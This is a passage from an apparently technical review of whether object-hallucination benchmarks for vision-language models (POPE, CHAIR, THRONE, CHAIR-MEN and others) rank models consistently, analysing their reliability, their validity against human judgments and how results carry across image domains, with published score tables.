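In that one case, though, LLaVA's F1 on POPE rose from 73.0 to 86.1 while its descriptions got worse. The older version said "yes" far too often, and the newer one did so less. Sensitivity (*d′*, calculated from the published precision and recall) also rose, from about 1.6 to 2.2, so the newer version was better at telling present objects from absent ones. In the descriptions, precision fell from 79.9% to 69.9% and recall from 65.3% to 56.4%, which means the newer version invented more objects and mentioned fewer of the real ones. One possible reason is that its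 developers had added standard question-answering datasets to its training, which could improve short answers without helping long descriptions.

### Comparisons with fewer models

Li and colleagues tested five models on both CHAIR and POPE in 2023, and the two metrics agree much better in their results. The rank correlation between CHAIR-i and F1 on POPE's random split is 0.9 for the short captions and 0.7 for the longer descriptions. But three of the five models said "yes" to at least 95% of POPE's questions, so the F1 scores of those three are within two points of each other and their order means little. The metrics agree mainly that InstructBLIP was best and MiniGPT-4 second.

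*Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three more recent models on POPE, CHAIR and a new benchmark, MVH-Bench. In MVH-Bench, a model is given two pictures of one scene from different viewpoints. A question might ask what the person in a white top is doing in a scene where someone in a black top is doing something else. Half of the questions test whether the model confuses two people or objects, and the other half test whether it confuses the two views. Each half has a maximum score of 500.

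| Model | POPE accuracy | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | MVH-Bench, people and objects | MVH-Bench, views | MVH-Bench, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 89.6 | 31.2 | 8.8 | 237 | 142 | 379 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 87.4 | 43.2 | 11.1 | 201 | 173 | 373 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.8 | 47.4 | 13.1 | 232 | 258 | 490 |

POPE and CHAIR rank the three models in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in six. The model they rank last comes first on MVH-Bench. Park and colleagues conclude that a low hallucination rate on the older tests does not carry over to scenes with several views.

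The reversal comes almost entirely from the questions about views. On the other half of the questions, InternVL3 slightly leads Qwen2.5-VL, as it does on POPE and CHAIR. The view questions refer to "view 1" or "view 2", so a model also has to keep track of which image is which. Confusing two visible things is a different trait from inventing an absent one, so it belongs in another row of the table. The disagreement with MVH-Bench therefore doesn't count against POPE or CHAIR. If anything, it is weak evidence of their discriminant validity, since it suggests that their scores don't simply follow a model's general ability with images.

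Two tests can rank models similarly and still disagree about whether a particular change helps. When Park and colleagues applied a decoding method they had developed to LLaVA-OneVision, POPE accuracy rose slightly, from 87.4% to 88.0%, and CHAIR-i improved from 11.1% to 10.1%, but CHAIR-s worsened from 43.2% to 47.8%. The captions named more objects, 10.6 on average instead of 8.8, so more captions contained at least one error.

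### The same benchmark in different words

Before comparing two tests with each other, it helps to know how well each one agrees with itself. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, examined six existing hallucination benchmarks using 20 versions of nine open models. They borrowed four measures from the study of psychological tests:

- Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the models' scores in two runs with different random seeds.
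- Parallel-forms reliability is the correlation between scores on the original benchmark and on a reworded version.
- Content validity is the share of sampled items that people judged to be correctly labelled and relevant to the intended kind of hallucination.
- Criterion validity is the correlation between the automatic scores and human grades for the same responses.

| Benchmark | Task | Test-retest | Parallel forms | Content | Criterion |
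|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes or no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, questions | Yes or no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, descriptions | Captioning | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captioning | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| MMHal | Open questions | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Open questions | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

MMHal and GAVIE use a language model to grade free-form answers, which may be why their scores vary more between runs. All the correlations are Pearson coefficients rather than rank correlations, so they measure how closely the scores follow a straight line.

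POPE's scores are almost perfectly repeatable, but they predict little about scores on a version in which Yan and colleagues negated every question, reversing the correct answers. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79% on the original questions to 50% on the negated ones, only 2% of which it answered "yes". Otter's accuracy fell from 66% to 46%, and it answered "yes" to 76% of the original questions and 80% of the negated ones.

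The coefficient of 0.36 partly measures how well models handle negation. A model that gives the same answer to a question and its negative is right about one exactly when it is wrong about the other, so

*accuracy on the negated version = 1 − accuracy on the original*

The correlation between the two versions would be −1 if every model behaved this way, and +1 if every model understood negation perfectly and judged the images consistently. A mix of both types can produce almost any value in between. The negated question is also ambiguous in English, because someone who answers "no" to "Is there no chair?" may mean that there is no chair. POPE would probably look more reliable under a milder rewording. But the test does show that some models' answers depend more on the form of the question than on its meaning, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats POPE as a measure of grounding.

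The caption prompt changed only slightly, from "Describe the image" to "Provide a description of the image." The table shows how three of the models responded on AMBER.

| Model | Average words | AMBER's CHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (with Flan-T5-XXL) | 105 → 10 | 15.1% → 3.7% |
| InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B | 56 → 23 | 10.9% → 4.4% |
| Otter | 47 → 63 | 10.2% → 12.8% |

The same version of InstructBLIP moved from outside the top five to second place on OpenCHAIR. The model wrote a different kind of caption, which can explain the change without a scoring error. The low coefficients for the captioning benchmarks mean that a score describes the model's behaviour with the prompt used, and may not hold for another prompt with the same meaning.

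The figures are too imprecise to rank the benchmarks by reliability. With 20 models, the approximate 95% interval is −0.1 to 0.7 for POPE's 0.36 and 0.1 to 0.8 for AMBER's descriptions. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the 20 are variants of the same model.

### Two traits, or one trait measured badly

Low reliability offers one explanation for the disagreement between THRONE and POPE. Random error in two tests weakens the correlation between them. If *r* is the correlation that perfect tests would show, and the two real tests have reliabilities *a* and *b*, then

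*expected correlation = r × √(ab)*

The parallel-forms reliability is 0.36 for POPE and 0.53 for AMBER's descriptions. Even if describing and answering drew on exactly the same trait (*r* = 1), two tests with these reliabilities would correlate at only about 0.44, the square root of their product. The correlations of 0.2 and 0.4 that Kaul and colleagues found are therefore not clear evidence of two traits.

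This calculation depends on which kind of reliability is used. With test-retest reliabilities, the square root is about 0.97, and unreliability explains almost nothing. Kaul and colleagues used one fixed prompt for each task, so rewording added no variation to their scores. But if the goal is to measure a model's general tendency to invent objects, its reaction to one particular prompt counts as error. The formula also assumes that errors are random, whereas a tendency to answer yes is systematic. Nobody seems to have measured THRONE's parallel-forms reliability.

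There are reasons to expect that hallucinating objects when answering questions and when describing images are two separate traits. A question names the object, so the model only has to decide whether it is there, while in a description the model must choose what to mention and when to stop. The mistakes Kaul and colleagues found in descriptions fit this difference. They checked 90 descriptions by hand and found 71 wrongly mentioned objects. Of these, 69 were outright inventions and two were understandable confusions with something similar, such as a squash racket described as a tennis racket.

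A training experiment in the same paper suggests that the metrics partly measure the same thing. Kaul and colleagues trained two versions of LLaVA to list which objects were present or absent, with their rough locations, before doing anything else. The table shows the scores before and after this training.

| Model | THRONE | POPE F1 | POPE-C F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.3 | 76.5 → 81.5 | 73.0 → 82.8 | 14.3 → 21.7 |
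| LLaVA-1.5 | 66.8 → 84.1 | 86.1 → 86.7 | 69.7 → 73.7 |

Every score improved, as one would expect if the tests had something in common, but the sizes of the gains hardly correspond. LLaVA-1.5 gained 17 points on THRONE and less than one on POPE, while LLaVA-1.3 gained twice as much on POPE as on THRONE. The shared improvement may also come from the procedure, because the trained models listed objects before writing each description, which made describing an image more like answering a series of questions about it.

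Yan and colleagues' benchmark, HQH, uses open questions about objects, attributes and scenes. The rank correlation between object errors and attribute errors, calculated from their results for 30 models and variants, is about 0.89. These are different traits measured by the same method, yet their correlation is far above the 0.2 between two tests of object hallucination. Campbell and Fiske regarded such a pattern as a warning that the method determines the scores more than the trait does.

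The two correlations come from different sets of models, which weakens the comparison. The models tested in HQH range from early systems with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4o, with object error rates from 30% to 82%. When models differ this much in general ability, the better ones tend to score better on every metric, which raises all the correlations. Kaul and colleagues compared models of similar size. A proper test would measure all four cells of the table on the same models, and no one seems to have done this for object hallucination.

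On present evidence, describing an image and answering questions about it seem to share some ability, but each also depends heavily on tendencies specific to the task and the prompt. POPE tests only answers to questions, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether a model invents objects in its descriptions.

### Human grades for the same responses

For the criterion coefficients, Yan and colleagues randomly sampled items from each benchmark and had people mark whether the models' responses contained anything inconsistent with the image. POPE's coefficient of 0.96 is the highest of the six.

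The coefficient tests the scoring, not the models' grounding, because people graded the same responses as the automatic metric. For "yes" or "no" responses, the automatic and human verdicts differ only if the label is wrong or the model adds something to its answer. Yan and colleagues often saw models give the right answer and then contradict it in an explanation. A model that said "yes" to everything would score about 50% with either method, and this perfect agreement would not show whether it used the image. The coefficient also does not show whether models that do well on POPE invent few objects elsewhere.

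The 0.96 correlation is compatible with the label errors in POPE because Yan and colleagues tested very unequal models, with accuracies from near chance to at least 79%. Label errors that shift scores by a few points cannot hide differences that large. Yan and colleagues found 16% of the sampled items invalid, close to the 14% to 15% that RePOPE classed as wrong or ambiguous. RePOPE's corrections left the ranking of 17 models almost unrelated to the original one, but those models had F1 scores within 4.4 points of each other. A high correlation across very unequal models therefore does not mean that the score can rank good ones.

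The coefficient is 0.88 for AMBER's descriptions. Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to people counting wrong attributes and relations as well as invented objects. A metric that checks only objects cannot match those judgments perfectly, even if it makes no mistakes.

OpenCHAIR has a far larger vocabulary, yet its coefficient is only 0.68. One likely cause is that it tends to flag objects that are in the picture, as Ben-Kish and colleagues found in their own manual check. The intervals overlap (roughly 0.7 to 0.95 for AMBER and 0.3 to 0.9 for OpenCHAIR) and the two benchmarks use different images, so the result is weak evidence that OpenCHAIR is worse. It does, however, show that a longer word list is not enough to ensure agreement with people.

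HQH scored 0.96 on criterion validity and 0.99 on parallel-forms reliability. Yan and colleagues designed it after finding weaknesses in the other six, so an independent test with new models would be more convincing.

### Preferences and ratings for individual captions

Rohrbach and colleagues compared CHAIR with human judgments when they introduced it in 2018. They chose 500 photographs and took one caption per photograph from each of five captioning programs. Three people scored each caption from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and the researchers averaged the scores. For each photograph, they correlated the five captions' average human scores with their scores from METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE, which compare a caption with captions written by people. They then added 1 − CHAIR to each metric and repeated the calculation. The table gives the correlations averaged over all photographs.

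| Metric | Alone | With CHAIR-s | With CHAIR-i |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.282 | 0.321 | 0.322 |
| METEOR | 0.269 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| SPICE | 0.248 | 0.277 | 0.281 |

The gains look small partly because CHAIR could affect only some of the photographs. On the full test set, the five programs hallucinated in between 7% and 14% of their captions. If their errors were independent, about 60% of photographs would have no flagged caption among the five. For those photographs, adding CHAIR would raise all five scores equally and leave the correlation unchanged. The whole gain of 0.04 for CIDEr would come from the other 40%, where it would average about 0.1. But the programs often made the same mistake about the same photograph, so the gain probably came from even fewer photographs.

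This study supports CHAIR as a useful addition to other metrics, but it does not report a correlation for CHAIR alone. It also measured preference rather than faithfulness. People who score captions by how much they like them may reward detail or good style, so a dull but accurate caption can score lower than a lively one that mentions an object missing from the image.

The same paper contains better evidence that CHAIR measures more than general caption quality. When developers trained the captioning model TopDown to raise its CIDEr score, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of captions with a hallucination, as measured by CHAIR, also rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

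In *FaithScore*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2023) had three annotators directly judge the faithfulness of about 180 answers by LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The prompts were requests for descriptions, conversational questions and questions that needed reasoning. The annotators split the descriptive parts of each answer into simple facts and marked the ones that the image did not support. An answer got 5 if all its facts were right, 4 if fewer than a third were wrong, and so on down to 1 if all were wrong. The table shows how well four automatic metrics matched these ratings.

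| Metric | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Score | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| SPICE | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| FaithScore | 0.48 | 0.38 |

CHAIR did no better than SPICE, which was not designed to detect hallucinations. The ratings covered colours, counts and relations, which CHAIR ignores, and many of the answers were not captions. FaithScore had an advantage because it uses ChatGPT to split an answer into facts, and the annotators started from a list of facts that ChatGPT had written. Jing and colleagues also report Kendall's coefficient, which is higher than the rank correlation for both SPICE and FaithScore. It is normally lower on the same data, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

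CHAIR's 0.19 here and the 0.88 for AMBER's version of it seem to contradict each other, but one concerns single answers and the other concerns averages for whole models. Suppose that 20% of the variation in both the metric and the human ratings comes from real differences between models, and that the remaining 80% is independent noise in individual answers. The correlation across single answers is then 0.2. If each model's score is an average over 100 answers, the noise shrinks to a hundredth of its variance, and the correlation between the averages is

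*0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 0.96*

A metric can thus rank very different models correctly even if it is nearly useless for judging whether a particular caption is faithful. But averaging does not remove errors that recur throughout one model's captions, such as those caused by frequent use of the phrase "orange cat".

In *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning (2024)*, human judges compared two captions for each of a set of DOCCI images, one by LLaVA-1.5-7B and one by InstructBLIP, and chose the more factual. A new metric based on GPT-4o matched their choices better than existing metrics did. Choosing between captions spares judges from inventing a scale, but it does not show whether both captions were good or both were bad.

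### How far the raters agree

Human ratings also contain error, which limits how well any metric can match them. By the same formula as before, if human ratings have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect metric will correlate with them at only √0.6, about 0.77. Correcting CHAIR's correlation of 0.19 for ratings that unreliable would raise it to about 0.25, so disagreement among the raters is unlikely to be the main reason for its poor result. The correction adds more to higher correlations. It is hard to find a study from 2025 or 2026 that reports both how well CHAIR or POPE matches human judgments and how well the judges agree with each other.

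The closest recent work, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes a competition between programs that detect hallucinations. The 27 teams tried to predict which words in a response people would mark as hallucinated. The dataset has 20,000 responses in Chinese, English, French and Italian, mostly written by five open models. The organisers kept the annotators' disagreements, so a word that one of three people marked counts as one third hallucinated. The best systems reached an average correlation of 0.58 with these labels.

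Annotators can disagree a great deal. In one published example, they marked eight stretches of text in a response about a protest banner but were unanimous about only two. Vázquez and colleagues add that people agree more about mistakes that human writers inserted on purpose than about mistakes that models made. A metric may therefore look better on deliberate mistakes, like the swapped words in FOIL, than on real captions. The competition's images, such as a picture of a three-legged cat, came from datasets meant to provoke errors, so annotators could agree more on ordinary photographs.

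### Using an experiment as the standard

Human raters cannot judge grounding, even if they agree perfectly, because testing it requires an experiment that changes the visual evidence. *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) compared benchmarks for programs that answer questions about long videos and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same ability sometimes disagreed. For example, a system called EVA was the most accurate of five on one test of finding the relevant moment and the least accurate on another.

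Gong and colleagues then gave each program either the stretch of video that contained the answer or a random stretch of the same length. The difference in accuracy, 17 to 18 percentage points on average, measures how much the answers depend on the right evidence. Across nine configurations of the programs, none of five benchmark scores detectably predicted this difference.

With only nine configurations, a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. The result for individual questions is more informative. When a program found more of the relevant video, it was more likely to answer correctly, but its answer was no more likely to change when the researchers replaced the evidence. Between 42% and 65% of the correct answers had no support in the video.

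No equally large comparison seems to exist for CHAIR or POPE. The closest is the object-removal experiment by Moon and colleagues, which allows a comparison with CHAIR-i for only six models.

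## Whether models rank the same across image domains

The object-removal experiment by Moon and colleagues used COCO photographs, as did most other tests of CHAIR and POPE. A developer choosing a model for street scenes or a museum archive therefore has to assume that a ranking from COCO holds for those images.

This assumption belongs to the topic of measurement invariance, which *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes as a test working consistently across models, languages, domains and settings. In formal terms, a score *X* is invariant if

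*P(X | G, D) = P(X | G)*

where *G* is how strongly a model's answers depend on the visual evidence in the images and *D* is the domain the images come from. If two models are equally grounded, one on street scenes and the other on kitchens, they should have the same chance of getting any particular score.

### Three levels of invariance

Psychologists usually test invariance in stages, using a model of the kind that Kearns fitted to benchmark results. Each part of a test, such as one of POPE's three splits, has its own equation:

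*score = τ + λG + error*

The intercept *τ* is the expected score when *G* is zero, and the loading *λ* is the number of points that one unit of grounding adds. The levels differ in what has to be the same in every domain:

- Configural invariance requires the same parts of the test to reflect the same trait. It fails if a split measures grounding on street scenes but mainly a habit of answering "yes" on X-rays.
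- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that an improvement in grounding is worth the same number of points everywhere.
- Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Only at this level can a researcher compare average grounding between domains.

The full definition also covers the spread of the errors. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of water and energy saving, gives a typical procedure for the second and third levels. Researchers fit the equations twice, once with separate values for each group and once with equal values across groups, and accept invariance if each of three measures of fit changes by no more than 0.01.

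Equal rankings do not establish any of this. For example, three models might have grounding *G* of 1, 2 and 3. If the expected score is 50 + 10*G* on COCO and 50 + 2*G* on street scenes, the models score 60, 70 and 80 on COCO and 52, 54 and 56 on street scenes. The rank correlation is 1, but a two-point lead on street scenes reflects the same difference in grounding as a ten-point lead on COCO.

The gap between two methods can vary across datasets even when their order stays the same. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) compared its method with visual contrastive decoding on POPE questions about images from three datasets. Its method led by 1.0 points on COCO, 4.5 on GQA and 2.7 on A-OKVQA. The three datasets are not very different domains, though, since A-OKVQA uses COCO photographs and GQA's come from a collection that overlaps with COCO.

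A drop in scores does not establish bias either. In fog, a model may detect a distant car poorly and rely more on what streets usually contain. Its grounding is then weaker, and a good test should score it lower. The test is biased if the model detects the car as well as it would in clear weather but loses points because the annotators overlooked it. Rankings can also change legitimately, for example because one model is better at detecting objects in fog. An average score for each domain cannot distinguish these cases.

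### Testing one question at a time

Researchers can also look for bias in a single question. For "Is there a chair in the image?", they could ask many models about chairs in COCO photographs and in street scenes, and fit a logistic regression:

*log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂D + β₃θD*

Here *θ* is the model's grounding in the domain being tested, and *D* is 0 for COCO and 1 for street scenes. If the question works the same way in both domains, *β₂* and *β₃* are zero. A negative *β₂* means equally grounded models do worse on street scenes, perhaps because those annotators did not count folding stools as chairs. A nonzero *β₃* means the disadvantage varies with the model's grounding. With *β₀* = 0, *β₁* = 1, *β₂* = −1 and *β₃* = 0, a model with *θ* = 2 would be right about 88% of the time on COCO and 73% on street scenes.

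The comparison has to be between models of equal ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applied this kind of test to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Models available only through a company's service passed 77.6% of the items on average, and open models passed 50.7%. That gap alone is not evidence of bias, because the first group may be better at refusing. The paper therefore tested whether models with the same estimated ability had different chances of passing a particular item.

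Image domains add a complication because a chair in a street scene and a chair in another domain are different objects in different photographs. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) faced a similar problem with translated benchmarks and checked whether the questions kept the same order of difficulty in every language. It did not run the item-by-item test because that test requires matching models on ability, and the language itself affects how well models perform. For hallucination, a researcher would need many photographs of chairs from each domain and a separate measurement of grounding on them.

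### What hallucination studies lack

There seems to be no formal invariance or item-response study of CHAIR or POPE. Item response theory, the usual framework for such work, estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) and *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) apply it to tests that combine images and text. The second describes a version that separates a model's visual ability from its textual ability, which could help with questions a model can guess from the wording. The closest study of hallucination benchmarks, by Yan and colleagues, measured reliability and validity but not invariance between image domains. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, calls the search for biased items across model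 families "still nascent".

Most hallucination studies include too few models to estimate even a simple rank correlation precisely. By the approximation used earlier for THRONE and POPE, a study needs about 31 models for an observed correlation of 0.9 to have a 95% interval that starts at 0.8, and more if some are versions of the same model. The number of models also limited the HarmBench audit, which compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic because no other named developer had enough for a stable comparison.

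Researchers also need answers to the same questions in both domains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used average scores because results for individual questions were unavailable for many benchmarks. CHAIR has a more basic problem because each model chooses which objects to mention, so models don't answer the same questions. POPE's questions and THRONE's questions about each description suit the method better.

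The hardest requirement to meet is a measure of grounding from outside the test. Researchers often match subjects on total score, but if the labels in one domain made every question equally unfair, the total would be unfair too, and the comparison would not reveal the bias. Experiments that change the image offer a better standard. Lan and colleagues replaced objects in POPE's photographs and counted how often models still answered "yes", and researchers could repeat this with street scenes. Without such an experiment, the evidence is mostly rankings from different sets of images.

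### THRONE on COCO and Objects365

Kaul and colleagues compare rankings most directly. They scored 11 models' descriptions of 5,000 COCO photographs and 5,110 photographs from Objects365, whose 365 categories include COCO's 80. They chose Objects365 because many vision-language models train on COCO, but none of the 11 had trained on Objects365. The table shows THRONE's main score.

| Model | COCO | Objects365 | Drop | Rank on COCO | Rank on Objects365 |
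|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Mistral | 77.5 | 51.5 | 26.0 | 1 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.3 | 76.5 | 45.9 | 30.6 | 2 | 5 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.1 | 48.0 | 28.1 | 3 | 3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 75.5 | 44.9 | 30.6 | 4 | 6 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 75.2 | 46.8 | 28.4 | 5 | 4 |
| LRV-Instruction-v2 | 73.5 | 43.3 | 30.2 | 6 | 7 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 68.7 | 42.8 | 25.9 | 7 | 8.5 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2.1 | 68.1 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 8 | 8.5 |
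| LLaVA-1.5 | 66.8 | 48.4 | 18.4 | 9 | 2 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 66.7 | 42.6 | 24.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Otter | 22.9 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 11 | 11 |

Kaul and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 and conclude that a COCO score indicates a model's intrinsic level of hallucination. But they left out one model as an outlier, without naming it. The correlation across all 11 models, calculated for this report from their scores, is about 0.70, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.2 to 0.9.

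The missing model is almost certainly LLaVA-1.5, which ranks ninth on COCO and second on Objects365. Leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.94, whereas leaving out Otter, which is far behind on both datasets, lowers it to 0.60. A researcher can reasonably ask how the other ten models behave, but LLaVA-1.5 is the most important case for a developer, because anyone choosing by the COCO scores would have rejected it.

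Omissions alone do not explain why LLaVA-1.5 overtook LLaVA-1.3 on Objects365, since precision fell by 27 points for LLaVA-1.3 and by only 16 for LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.3 may have fallen behind partly because its training relied more on data built from COCO labels. But some of the question-answering datasets used to train LLaVA-1.5 also use COCO photographs, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

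The average drop of about 26 points partly reflects a longer category list, so it does not measure how much harder the new photographs are. THRONE's readers now answer questions about 365 categories instead of 80, so they would produce more false alarms per description even at the same error rate per question. Recall also fell, from 72% to 34% for InstructBLIP, partly because a description that mentions the same few objects covers a smaller share of a longer list.

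### New photographs and new categories

Changing the photographs and the category list separately helps separate their effects. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, by Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, does this with POPE. It keeps the original questions about COCO photographs and adds two sets about Objects365 photographs, one using only COCO's 80 categories and the other using only Objects365's other 285.

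They trained and tested 16 models from four systems. Three of the systems used different language models (Llama-3, Phi-3 and Vicuna), and the fourth used Vicuna with a different connecting module. The table gives average accuracy over all 16 models, calculated from the published results.

| POPE split | COCO photographs | Objects365 photographs, COCO categories | Objects365 photographs, other categories |
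|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.9 | 80.0 | 74.7 |
| Popular | 83.5 | 73.7 | 69.5 |
| Adversarial | 80.1 | 70.7 | 63.4 |

Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points when the photographs changed but the categories stayed the same, and by another 4 to 7 when the categories changed too. On the adversarial questions about new categories, the models were closer to chance than to their COCO accuracy. COCO accuracy therefore overstates how well these models answer such questions elsewhere.

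The order of the models changed much less. Between the first and last columns, the rank correlation is about 0.88 on the random split, 0.81 on the popular split and 0.92 on the adversarial split. This is encouraging for POPE, but the 16 models are versions of only four systems. A tendency to say "yes" or "no" could also carry over from one set of photographs to another, which would keep the ranking stable even though part of it had nothing to do with grounding.

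### CHAIR-MEN

Geigle and colleagues also wanted to apply CHAIR to all 365 categories. The original program would have needed a new synonym list and new rules for exceptions such as "baby elephant". They replaced its string matching with embeddings and called the result CHAIR-MEN, for "matching using embeddings of noun phrases". It works in four steps:

1. A language tool extracts every noun phrase from the caption.
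2. A sentence encoder turns each phrase and each category name into an embedding.
3. The program compares the phrase with the categories labelled in the image. If the best match has a similarity above 0.73, the phrase counts as a correct mention.
4. Otherwise it compares the phrase with the absent categories. A match above 0.78 counts as a hallucination, and the program ignores any phrase without a match.

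Checking the present categories first, with a lower threshold, reduces the risk that a correct phrase will match a similar object that is absent. Geigle and colleagues chose the thresholds so that CHAIR-MEN would give roughly the same scores as the original CHAIR on COCO. This makes the two metrics easy to compare, but it also carries over any tendency of CHAIR to count too many or too few hallucinations. Matching scores on COCO also doesn't show that the thresholds suit the other 285 categories, which include many more similar names.

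They describe the two metrics' scores on COCO as highly proportional, but the rank correlation calculated from their tables is only about 0.74 for the 16 models' short captions. A Llama-3 version ranks sixth under CHAIR-MEN and thirteenth under CHAIR. Models this similar can therefore change places when only the matching rule changes.

CHAIR-MEN's model rankings on COCO and Objects365 have a correlation of 0.59. Most of this correlation comes from the four models with the alternative connecting module, which did badly on both datasets. Without them, the correlation is 0.03. This drop is weak evidence that rankings change between datasets, because the other 12 models' hallucination rates on COCO are all between 3.1% and 3.8%. With about 8,000 recognised objects per model, each rate has a standard error of roughly 0.2 points, so much of the order could be due to chance.

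The level of the scores is a more serious concern. The table compares CHAIR-MEN with FaithScore, which uses an image model to check each fact in a caption and needs no category list or labels. The figures are averages over the 16 models, calculated from the published results.

| | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated objects, CHAIR-MEN | 3.8% | 13.6% |
| Unsupported facts, FaithScore | 8.9% | 11.6% |
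| Hallucinated objects per 100 captions | 6 | 26 |
| Unsupported facts per 100 captions | 41 | 53 |

CHAIR-MEN counted about 20 more hallucinated objects per 100 captions on Objects365, but FaithScore counted only about 12 more unsupported facts of any kind. An invented object should normally produce at least one unsupported fact, so at least one metric probably worked differently on the two datasets. CHAIR-MEN may have counted more real objects as hallucinated because of missing labels or confusion between similar categories. FaithScore's image model may also have marked more false statements about unfamiliar photographs as supported. We therefore can't treat the rise from 3.8% to 13.6% simply as an increase in hallucination.

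### Training models to locate objects

Geigle and colleagues mainly wanted to test a popular idea for reducing hallucination, which is to train models to connect words with bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark where objects are. Researchers call this a grounding objective, but it is different from grounding in the sense of an answer depending on visual evidence. A model could learn to draw accurate boxes on request and still rely on what scenes typically contain when it writes a caption.

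Each of the four systems had one version without such training and three with it. Of those three, one learned to find a described region and to describe a given region, another learned to write captions that include each object's coordinates, and the third learned both. The rest of the training was the same. The table compares the CHAIR-MEN scores of the version without such training and the version that learned both.

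| System | COCO, without / with both | Objects365, without / with both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 3.84 / 3.63 | 14.51 / 12.48 |
| Phi-3 | 3.28 / 3.68 | 12.99 / 12.27 |
| Vicuna | 3.68 / 3.64 | 12.44 / 12.60 |
| Vicuna, alternative connector | 4.73 / 5.15 | 15.82 / 16.68 |

Training with boxes had no consistent effect. The 2-point improvement for Llama-3 on Objects365 is probably larger than chance would produce, but Vicuna did slightly worse with either connecting module. The models did learn the new task, and Vicuna located 62% of the described regions correctly after learning to find regions and 74% after also learning to write captions with boxes. However, one model mentioned a woman in a caption who was not in the picture and drew a box for her. In another picture, it drew a correct box around a rhinoceros but called it an elephant.

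On POPE, training models to find and describe image regions raised average accuracy by 3.8 points on the adversarial questions about non-COCO categories, but lowered it by about 5.5 points on the random split. The same pattern appeared on COCO, with smaller changes. A shift towards answering "no" could explain both results, because it would prevent more false alarms on the adversarial split than on the random one, while missing the same number of present objects on both. This is a guess, because Geigle and colleagues do not report how often the models answered "yes".

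Geigle and colleagues also asked the trained models to include boxes while writing captions. On Objects365 this lowered the CHAIR-MEN rate by up to 2.4 points, but object coverage fell by 2 to 4 points, so some of the small improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects. They caution that they trained with less data than many developers use, and that an effect could still appear at a larger scale.

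### COCO in the training data

All 16 models had trained on COCO captions, which are commonly used to train vision-language models. Geigle and colleagues argue that results on COCO therefore underestimate hallucination. Training on COCO could teach a model to recognise the objects in the dataset better, which would be a real improvement on similar photographs, or it could teach the model only to follow the dataset's conventions.

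The ranking would not change if every model benefited equally, but developers use different mixtures of data. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that researchers cannot assume invariance between language models when their training differs in this way. The lower scores on Objects365 fit Geigle and colleagues' argument but do not prove it, because the photographs may also be harder. A cleaner test would use new photographs collected and labelled by COCO's rules.

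Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, give some older evidence of what COCO scores can miss. They trained captioning models on COCO and tested them on both COCO and nocaps, a dataset designed to include objects that COCO captions rarely mention. To use CHAIR on nocaps, they grouped the 600 Open Images classes into 139 broader categories. The table shows CHAIR-i for the six models with results on both datasets. "Tuned" means the developers trained the model further to raise its CIDEr score.

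| Model | COCO | nocaps, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| OFA Large, tuned | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| OFA Large | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| BLIP Large | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| BLIP Base | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| VinVL Base | 5.3 | 12.1 |
| VinVL Base, tuned | 5.7 | 17.4 |

The best model on COCO ranks fourth on nocaps. Tuning lowered OFA's hallucination rate on COCO but raised it on nocaps. It raised VinVL's rate on both, by 0.4 points on COCO and 5.3 on nocaps. The rank correlation across the six models is about 0.65, but this estimate is too imprecise to generalize much to other models.

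A second experiment shows an even larger difference in scale. Dai and colleagues gave the same captioning system different kinds of training before the COCO captions:

| Earlier caption training | COCO | nocaps, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 24.2 |
| Visual Genome, short captions of image details | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| CC3M, three million captioned web images | 6.0 | 8.3 |

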